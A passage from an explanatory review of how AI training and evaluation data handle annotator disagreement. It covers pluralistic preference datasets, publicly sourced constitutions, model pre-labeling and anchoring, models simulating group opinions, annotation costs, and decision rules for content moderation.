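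Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Smaller groups tended to choose worse models, and groups made up only of men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. In the American data, groups of 100 White people chose models with better average ratings across the population than representative groups of 100 did, but non-White people were worse off, which the average alone would not show.

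No model was most people's first choice. The most popular one in the United States had a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it appeared with three others, well above the 25% expected by chance.

### What people can choose from

Annotators can only choose from the replies they are shown. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to test how much this limit matters. Participants saw everyday requests, each with four replies. Two replies represented opposing values, a third balanced them, and the fourth was the usual reply from the model Llama 3.3. The main analysis used two scales from an international survey of values. One runs from traditional to secular, and the other from "survival", which stresses economic and physical security, to self-expression.

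People in every country differed widely. The researchers then gave 21 language models the same requests in English, and nearly all the replies leaned toward secular and self-expression values. By the researchers' measure, the models' replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. This figure may be too low, because the main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose Llama's usual reply.

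The lack of variety limits what a model can learn in training. In sets of four replies that a model had generated independently, only 15% included one with traditional values and 30% one with survival values. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model for all four at once and told it to "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They then used both kinds of reply to train models, each toward one of the four values. Models trained on the independently generated replies beat the originals only about as often as chance would predict, while those trained on the varied replies won about 70–90% of the time.

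GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies in this experiment and judged the results. That is a fair way to compare two kinds of training data, but it doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the trained model's replies.

The team used the same remedy to build a large dataset, Community Alignment, with real annotators. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can see how opinions differ on each one. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices. In PRISM, only one person judged each set of replies, and the median participant had 6 conversations, compared with 26 in Community Alignment. PRISM covers a wider range of countries, but Community Alignment is better for studying individuals and disagreement about particular replies.

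### Letting the public write the principles

Another approach is to ask people for rules instead of comparisons. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, that the model uses to evaluate and improve its own replies. Anthropic normally wrote its own constitution, but for *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), it worked with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to get one from the public.

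About 1,000 American adults could vote on proposed rules for an AI model or add their own through the online discussion platform Polis, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. The researchers selected rules by the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. This model was less biased on nine social dimensions than the one trained on the company's own list, and Huang and colleagues found that it performed equally well on other tasks.

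People can read and argue about a written principle, which is hard to do with thousands of comparisons. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process is still a kind of majority rule. In the running example, a principle against such comments would need support from well beyond the targeted group, which has only 20% of the votes. The researchers also had some influence over what the principles meant, because they rewrote them.

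Principles can be too general to predict what people want in a particular case. In PRISM, what participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with what they valued in conversations. The model may also fail to apply a principle. *C3AI* (2025) observed that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows each principle in its constitution. A lower average bias score doesn't show which of the public's rules had any effect.

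### When a model labels first

All these projects depend on people's time. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, or roughly £15,750 in total. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour. If each comparison took two minutes, the whole dataset would have cost at least $218,000 in pay. A language model can produce labels for far less, in many languages and at any hour. It can also spare people some unpleasant work. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the mental-health risks for workers who read toxic or disturbing material for long periods.

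Many projects therefore have a model label each item first and ask a person to accept or correct the label. This works well when the right answer is obvious once pointed out. On contested items, it can cause anchoring, in which people's judgments stay close to an answer they have seen. Even a person's own earlier answer can anchor them, which is why Kirk and colleagues hid their sliders' numeric values. In their review of annotation research, Munir and colleagues also warn about the effect of turning annotators into checkers.

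Suppose a model suggests "not abusive" for the comment in the running example, and a quarter of the people who would have called it abusive accept the suggestion. The share of "abusive" labels falls from 40% to 30%, and from 80% to 60% within the targeted group. Two random annotators now agree 58% of the time instead of 52%, so the data look more reliable. If the developers then test the same model on these labels, it matches 70% of them instead of 60%, partly because some annotators accepted its suggestion. Paying people by the item would make this worse, since accepting a label takes less time and thought than changing it.

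A project can avoid most of this by asking people for their own label before showing them the model's. It can also hide the suggestion on a random sample of items and check whether people agree with the model less often on those items. Some of the difference may come from suggestions that helped people correct mistakes, so the project would also need to check which labels changed.

### Whether models can stand in for people

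A model that replaces human annotators may be good at applying a written definition but bad at predicting how people would judge something for themselves. GPT-4o applied definitions fairly well in a study by Zhang and colleagues. When choosing which of two replies was more secular or more traditional, it matched 86% of 120 hand-made labels. For self-expression and survival, it matched 78%. These results don't show that it can predict how many people in Brazil would prefer the traditional reply.

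Sorensen and colleagues tested the second task with multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and a personality questionnaire. They compared the models' answers with people's before and after the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. On the opinion questions, that training made every model's answers less like the population's. The Jensen-Shannon distance to Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 (13B) and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma (7B), but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. On the personality questionnaire, only GPT-3 moved closer to people's answers.

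One likely reason is that a model first learns by predicting what comes next in huge amounts of text, which rewards it for matching how often people say different things. Training it as an assistant removes that reward, and its answers then tend to vary less than people's do. A hundred simulated members of the targeted group might all call the comment abusive, even though a fifth of the real members would not.

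A newer and larger test is Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, which covers 6,919 communities on Reddit. A model reads a description of a community and a post, along with about four comments on it. It then has to pick the comment the community liked best, or predict how its approval was divided among them. In another task, it sees how approval was divided and has to name the community. The table shows six of the 17 models:

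| Model | Picked the favorite comment | Divergence from the community's division (lower is better) | Named the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 0.136 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 0.131 | 84% |
| Grok-4 | 37% | 0.114 | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37% | 0.117 | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 34% | 0.183 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 0.113 | 29% |

The other eleven were versions of Qwen, Llama, GLM, InternLM and Mistral. Guessing would find the favorite about 25% of the time, so even the best model was only a little better than chance at predicting what these communities liked. The models were much better at recognizing a community than at predicting its preferences.

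DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest divergence in the table, but when it predicted how approval was divided, it ranked the right comment first less than 10% of the time. A model can keep its divergence low by giving every comment a similar share, without identifying which comments the community prefers. Lin and Wei attribute the weak results of reasoning models like this one on some tasks to the rigid question format. They also limited every model to 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, which may have hurt results by cutting off models that reason at length before answering.

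The benchmark's labels are uncertain too. Reddit publishes only the difference between votes for and against a comment, so Lin and Wei had to estimate both counts. Votes also depend on how many people saw a comment. In a fourth task, models wrote replies in a community's style. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote, and one of them, GPT-4o, was also one of the models tested. All 17 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

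More training on group data could help. Lin and Wei trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on their community data, and it predicted individuals' survey answers better than a model that was only prompted. But accuracy fell for communities with few subscribers. This weakens the argument that models can help cover groups that are hard to recruit, because those may also be the groups whose answers models predict least accurately.

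A cheaper compromise is to use a model for most of the labels and people for a random sample. Suppose a model labels 22% of 10,000 comments as abusive. Members of the targeted group then label a random 500 of these comments and mark 30% as abusive, compared with the model's 22% for the same 500. The project can add the eight-point difference to the model's overall figure and estimate that the group would find about 30% of all the comments abusive. This corrects the overall figure but doesn't show which of the other 9,500 labels are wrong, and it still requires enough people from the group to label the sample.

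## When to keep disagreement and when to settle on one label

Keeping disagreement takes extra labels, a more complicated model or more staff time, and sometimes the gain is small, so a team should know what it would gain. Most projects still reduce each item to one label, and there are good reasons to do so.

### The case for one label

A team that needs only one label per comment can ask one or three people and spend the rest of its budget on labeling more comments, which is often the better use of the money. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

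Using a single label often gives about as good results, too. On the Gab posts, giving each annotator an output layer only slightly raised F1 against the majority labels. On irony, only one LeWiDi team did significantly better than a baseline that assumed each annotator would give their usual answer. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which single labels could beat soft labels on F1, although soft labels brought the model's probabilities closer to the spread of human judgments. Developers of a filter that only has to make a yes-or-no decision may reasonably care more about F1.

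Using one label under a written rule also makes someone accountable for the decision. If a platform removes a comment for breaking rule 4, the commenter can read rule 4, argue that it doesn't apply, and complain to the people who wrote it. It is harder to contest a score that a model has computed from the predicted opinions of hundreds of annotators.

A rule also treats like cases alike. Three annotators drawn at random would vote "abusive" on the running example 35% of the time. If someone posted the comment twice and a different trio judged each copy, the copies would get different labels 46% of the time. Annotators with detailed guidelines agreed 94% of the time in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Consistency is a reason to prefer a rule to a vote, so it also counts against ordinary crowdsourced majority labels.

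The most serious argument against keeping all disagreement is that some of it comes from ignorance or prejudice, which the dataset then preserves. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue against majority voting using the example of models that wrongly flag posts in African American English as toxic. But if 30% of annotators call a harmless post toxic because they don't know the dialect, a soft label turns their mistake into a 30% toxicity score, while a majority vote discards it. If 60% make the mistake, the vote turns it into the ground truth. A clear rule, applied by people who know the dialect, would avoid both results.

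Some apparent dissent is only missing data. Öhman and colleagues studied three annotators who labeled emotions in 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One chose an emotion for 1,593 passages, another for 1,369, and the third for only 184. A program that read the third annotator's blanks as "no emotion" would count that person as a consistent dissenter, though they may have just left most of the form empty.

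### Sharpening the task first

Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, argue that researchers should remove the causes of disagreement. They see disagreement as a sign that the task was badly designed or described, unless the researchers set out to study differing views. They oppose deleting disputed items and are wary of majority votes, because both hide the flaw. For a dataset meant to serve as ground truth, they want perfect agreement between annotators (a score of 1).

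In one of their examples, annotators in a study said how many missiles explode, answering "some", "most" or "all". Those who answered "some" probably meant the missiles that actually explode, while the others probably meant missiles' potential to explode. Guidelines could specify the second sense, but annotators might still disagree about whether faulty missiles count, and the team would then have to revise the guidelines again.

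The procedure has six steps:

1. Settle the research question and derive an annotation task from it.
2. Write the guidelines, including an "ambiguous" option that requires a reason.
3. Make sure that all annotators understand the key concepts in the same way.
4. Have each annotator label alone.
5. Compare the labels.
6. Trace each disagreement to an unclear task, unequal background knowledge, inconsistency, a difference of interpretation or a slip. Then return to whichever step can fix it.

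Oortwijn and colleagues describe two teams that used it. One judged whether paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave evidence of his views on epistemology, the study of knowledge. Its kappa was about 0.65 before discussion and 1 afterward. The other checked how sources had been chosen for articles in a history of philosophy journal and how broad the articles' claims were. This team started with a kappa of 0.71 and also resolved every disagreement. Of these, 62% came from an annotator's inconsistency, 21% from unclear instructions, 10% from unequal expertise and 7% from slips. Kappa was only about 0.45 on the two questions about "wide-scope claims", a term the team hadn't defined beforehand.

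These figures are a reason not to assume that careful annotators disagree mainly because they see the world differently. But a group that talks until everyone agrees will always reach a kappa of 1. A better test would be to give the final guidelines to a new team and see whether it chose the same labels without discussion. Both teams also consisted of academics working on philosophy texts, where nobody stood to gain or lose from the label. Oortwijn and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure suits crowdsourcing poorly.

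They have a good answer to the objection that people hold different values, which is that the task should specify whose perspective annotators judge from. A team could replace "Is this comment abusive?" with "Would most members of the targeted group find it abusive?" For the running example, the answer is yes, which a survey of the group could check. A second task could use the same question for the general public, where the answer is no. Each task now has one correct label, as conceptual pluralism would recommend. The platform still has to decide which answer to act on, and better guidelines can't settle that.

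### Sincere answers and tedious work

One of Valette's objections to perspectivism, in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?* (2024), is that it mistakes sincerity for truth. An honest label may show how a text struck an annotator, but that is a fact about the annotator. If such facts matter, Valette asks, why record people's culture but not whether they were tired, hungry or unhappy that day? In Valette's view, the labels end up describing the annotators when they should describe the text.

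This criticism is fair when researchers ask whether a text contains a threat and then treat every answer as equally good. It is less convincing when they want to measure people's reactions. Pollsters who report that 40% of people dislike something aren't confusing sincerity with truth. Valette also connects perspectivism with the idea that all truths are equal, but concedes that perspectivists don't claim to offer alternative scientific truths. A pluralist can still reject definitions that serve no purpose or fail tests of validity.

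The second complaint is about annotators' working conditions. Valette compares annotation to a production line, where people do tedious, solitary and badly paid tasks with no view of the whole. Perspectivism changes how their labels are used but not the job itself. In Valette's view, it makes discrimination measurable without fighting it. This complaint is harder to answer, because a dataset with 25 labels per comment needs far more of this work than one with three.

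Valette recommends that researchers build text collections more carefully, keep the surrounding context, and give annotators larger units that take more thought. For hate speech, a unit might be all the posts of one habitual offender. The extra context would also have helped with the GoEmotions comment. Valette also recommends texts that already have labels, such as reviews with ratings. Existing labels save labor, but they can measure the wrong thing, as Wikipedia's records of undone edits did. If a few skilled readers replace a large pool of annotators, the team will hear from fewer kinds of people.

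### Which disagreement is relevant

Fazelpour and Fleisher consider losing disagreement the greater danger. They use "perspectival homogenization" for any part of a system's development that unjustifiably excludes or weakens relevant disagreement. A majority vote can do this, as can the choice of whom to recruit or a decision to publish only merged labels. They call the harm both ethical (about fairness) and epistemic (about knowledge). If a moderation team outvotes the annotators who recognize a coded insult, its model will be less accurate, and the people the insult targets will suffer for it.

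Everything then depends on which disagreement counts as relevant. Fazelpour and Fleisher say plainly that some minority positions don't merit preservation. Their account suggests four questions:

- **Does the task need knowledge that people hold unevenly?** Complex or uncertain tasks often do, while routine ones mostly don't.
- **Does the person who disagrees have that knowledge?** Members of a marginalized group are more likely to understand how others mistreat it, but they don't get this understanding automatically. They develop it by reflecting on and resisting the mistreatment together, and outsiders who take part can share it.
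- **What reasons does the person give?** A poor reason lowers the weight of a judgment. If several people reach the same answer by different sound routes, its weight rises.
- **Who is worse off if the view disappears?** The case for keeping it is stronger if the system would otherwise fail people whom institutions have failed before.

These questions also apply to factual tasks. In one of their examples, several people check an AI system's output for privacy risks, and only one notices that somebody could identify a person by combining the output with another dataset. That person is correct, but a majority vote would discard their answer.

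The questions also help address prejudice. An annotator who calls a post toxic without understanding its dialect lacks the relevant knowledge and probably can't give a good reason. Like Oortwijn and colleagues, Fazelpour and Fleisher want annotators to explain themselves and respond to one another. Where meetings would cost too much, annotators could instead read a dissenter's written reasons.

When disagreement survives, Oortwijn and colleagues take it as a signal to redesign the task, while Fazelpour and Fleisher take it as evidence that anyone using the data should be less confident. The second approach is safer because nobody can keep redesigning a task forever. However, somebody has to judge whose reasons are good and whose experience is relevant, and a team could favor the people who already agree with it. These judgments also don't settle disagreements between two well-informed groups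 that want different things.

### What perspectivists leave unsaid

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), who support plural labels, argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that perspectivists often rely too heavily on demographics to explain disagreement, and that most still test their models against majority labels. They also criticize perspectivists for not stating the limits of acceptable disagreement. Someone may reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Few hate speech projects specify which labels would be equally unreasonable. If a project doesn't write that limit down, its recruitment and voting rule determine the limit instead, and people can't easily object to it.

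One proposal is for teams to place each task on a scale from "democratic" to "expert-driven". Every member's view should count when a community sets its own norms, but it would be unreasonable to ask people with no medical training to label a medical task. Experience can also be a kind of expertise, so a task about insults aimed at wheelchair users might sit nearer the expert end than it first appears. The scale doesn't determine where a given task belongs, but having to choose a position keeps a team from adopting majority rule by default.

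Fleisig and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment that complicates the case for clear rules. Balagopalan and colleagues asked some annotators whether an outfit matched a description, and others whether it broke a dress code that banned outfits matching that description. Those asked about the dress code were less likely to say that an outfit broke it than the others were to say that the outfit matched the description. Perhaps they were thinking about what would happen to the wearer. A platform that collects factual labels and applies its rule automatically could therefore punish more people than its annotators would have chosen to.

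### Disagreement that better design would remove

Sirotkina (2026) divides disagreement into two kinds in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how Americans react to political images. The first kind comes from overlapping categories, poor material, a badly designed task or unreliable annotators, and better design can reduce it. The second kind follows people's social and political identities, and Sirotkina argues that researchers should model it instead of averaging it away. Researchers who mistake the second kind for the first let whichever group dominates the annotator pool decide the label, while those who make the opposite mistake treat noise as a real difference in perspective.

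The study also has a practical way to check whether a difference between groups is real. It used about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 images by 5,575 adults, with a median of roughly 65 people per image. To test the gap between Democrats and Republicans, Sirotkina split each party's respondents at random into two halves, calculated the gap for every image in each half, and compared the results:

| Groups | Correlation between the two halves |
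|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.74 |
| Younger and older people | 0.27 |
| Women and men | 0.20 |
| Hispanic and non-Hispanic people | 0.11 |

The party gap mostly repeats, so it is unlikely to be chance. The other gaps barely repeat, so publishing them image by image would mean publishing mostly noise. Young and old people may still disagree. Each age group may have had only seven to ten people per image, which is too few to measure a modest gap. The usual three to five annotators per item are too few to run this test on a single item at all.

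However, this division has a weakness. A link to identity shows that disagreement is systematic, but not that both sides are right. Supporters of rival parties may estimate a crowd's size differently, but a careful count would still settle the matter. Conversely, two people with the same background can read "Nice work, genius" differently without either being wrong. Sirotkina accepts that the two kinds of disagreement lie on a continuum and that many cases mix them. A team should first look for a systematic pattern, then ask separately whether the people behind it could be wrong.

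### What each approach costs

Published figures allow a rough comparison. Annotators for D3CODE took a median of 13 minutes over 40 comments, or about 20 seconds for each. VariErr's two rounds of work took about 20 minutes per item. The table applies these times to 10,000 comments, at the £9 an hour that PRISM paid:

| Design | Annotators' time | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| One label per comment | 56 hours | £500 |
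| Three labels per comment | 167 hours | £1,500 |
| 25 labels per comment | 1,389 hours | £12,500 |
| Four people label, explain and review | About 3,300 hours | About £30,000 |

A project that already collects three labels per comment can store and publish all of them at almost no extra cost. It can also train on them using a shared model with an output layer for each annotator, which takes barely longer to train than a majority-label model. Costs rise steeply only when a team wants to know how opinion divides on each comment, or why.

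A test set can be much smaller, but perhaps not as small as earlier work suggested. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that earlier simulations treated each label as independent, although real annotators carry their habits from one item to the next. When they simulated annotators working through batches of social media comments, as people did for the original data, the smallest number of labels that reliably separated two models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

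Testing against the full spread of annotators' answers doesn't always take more labels than testing against the most popular one. In a similarly realistic simulation of annotators from DICES, comparing accuracy against the most popular label took 5,000 labels, while comparing the full spread of answers took 1,000. At 100 labels per conversation, though, 1,000 labels cover only ten conversations.

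The D3CODE and DICES papers don't report how much their annotators earned, and Oortwijn and colleagues give neither hours nor pay for their discussions. In the project on news about murdered women, pay for independent labeling came to at most about $12 a form, but that leaves out the workshops, the translation and the researchers' time. Staff time may well be the largest cost of methods that depend on meetings, and without that figure nobody can say whether talking until everyone agrees is cheaper than collecting 25 labels.

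The harm from wrong decisions is missing too, and most of it falls on people the project's budget doesn't account for. A badly chosen label does the platform very little harm if the people it drives away don't complain.

### Many views, one decision

A moderation system has to do something with each comment, however many views its dataset contains. Fazelpour and Fleisher support methods that delay resolving disagreement until a decision has to be made. The team then needs a rule for turning the views into an action.

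One way to write such a rule is to compare harms. In the running example, 160 members of the targeted group and 240 other people find the comment abusive, and 600 people don't. Suppose that removing the comment costs each of the 600 one unit of harm. Leaving it up costs each of the 240 one unit as well, and each of the 160 *h* units, because the comment is about them. The platform should remove it if:

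160*h* + 240 > 600

This is true when *h* is more than 2.25. A platform that counts everyone equally has set *h* at 1 and will leave the comment up, whether or not anybody there has thought about that choice. No dataset contains the right value of *h*, but the platform can tell users in a written rule which value it chose and apply that value to every comment. Plural data can therefore keep most of the accountability and consistency that people value in single labels, as long as the platform makes the rule public and fixes it before seeing the cases.

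Sometimes better options can reduce the conflict. In an example from Fleisig and colleagues, one annotator wants a reply without discrimination and another wants a short one. They may disagree about two existing replies, but a short reply without discrimination would satisfy both. Similarly, a platform could put a warning on a comment or stop recommending it, without removing it. Letting each user choose a filter also helps, but the platform must then decide how far that choice should extend. Fleisig and colleagues warn that a system that adapts to its users may support misinformation they already believe.

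### Five questions, three tasks

A team can decide how much disagreement to keep by working through five questions:

1. **Is there an independent check on the answer?** More opinions don't count. If there is a check, use it to settle labels and to find out which annotators to trust.
2. **Does the definition serve the purpose?** Label a small batch, ask people why they differed, and rewrite the guidelines until the remaining differences aren't about the wording.
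3. **Who bears the errors?** If they fall mainly on one group, recruit people who understand its situation and report the error rate for that group separately.
4. **Must the output be one action?** If so, write the decision rule before testing. If not, consider showing the range of views.
5. **Can the people affected contest it?** If they can't, set up an appeal before relying on the system, and keep the individual labels so that a reviewer can see who disagreed.

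The answers differ sharply for a printed digit, a skin lesion and a possibly abusive comment:

| Question | Printed digit | Skin lesion | Abusive comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check | The original file | A biopsy, for some patients | Only for facts, such as what a slang word means |
| Definition | Clear, with an "unreadable" option | Depends on whether the aim is a diagnosis or a referral | Contested |
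| Who bears the errors | The person the document concerns | The patient | The people targeted, or the writer |
| One action | Yes | Usually, to do a biopsy or wait | Yes, but not always removal |
| Chance to contest | Easy, by showing the document | A second opinion | Only if the platform offers an appeal |

A printed digit should get one final label. If two people read a smudged figure as 3 and 8, at least one of them is wrong, and the disagreement doesn't reflect a difference in values. The team only has to decide whether to pay for second readings. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added errors to the labels of a well-known collection of digit images and trained models on them. As errors became more common, relabeling old images became more useful than labeling new ones. Clean print produces few errors, so a team should label each digit once and save repeat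 readings for the smudged ones.

**The skin lesion** also has a true answer, but often nobody knows it yet. The team should keep each dermatologist's diagnosis as a measure of uncertainty, as Stutz and colleagues did, and replace these diagnoses with the biopsy result once it is available. If the purpose is only to decide who needs a biopsy, the team can merge two harmless conditions into one label, but a dispute over melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, matters a great deal. If missing a melanoma is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance of melanoma exceeds 1 in 20. If two out of ten dermatologists suspect melanoma, the majority label is "harmless", but a biopsy is probably the right choice. The team would have to check past biopsy results to learn how often such a split turns out to be cancer, and those results exist only for patients whom somebody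 thought worth testing.

**The abusive comment** is the case where the team should keep the most disagreement in the data but still settle on the firmest rule. The team should first remove unwanted disagreement by supplying missing context, explaining dialect and fixing gaps in the guidelines. It should then write the definition with people from the groups that comments target and people whose posts the filter is likely to flag by mistake. These participants need only a tactical consensus, which they can revise later. Annotators can give their own views while the team is deciding on the policy, but moderators who enforce it should follow prescriptive guidelines and record one decision per comment. The team should keep the annotators' earlier labels. If most of the successful appeals concern a kind of comment that the targeted group and other annotators had judged differently, the platform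 can use those labels to decide which part of its rule to reconsider and whom to consult.
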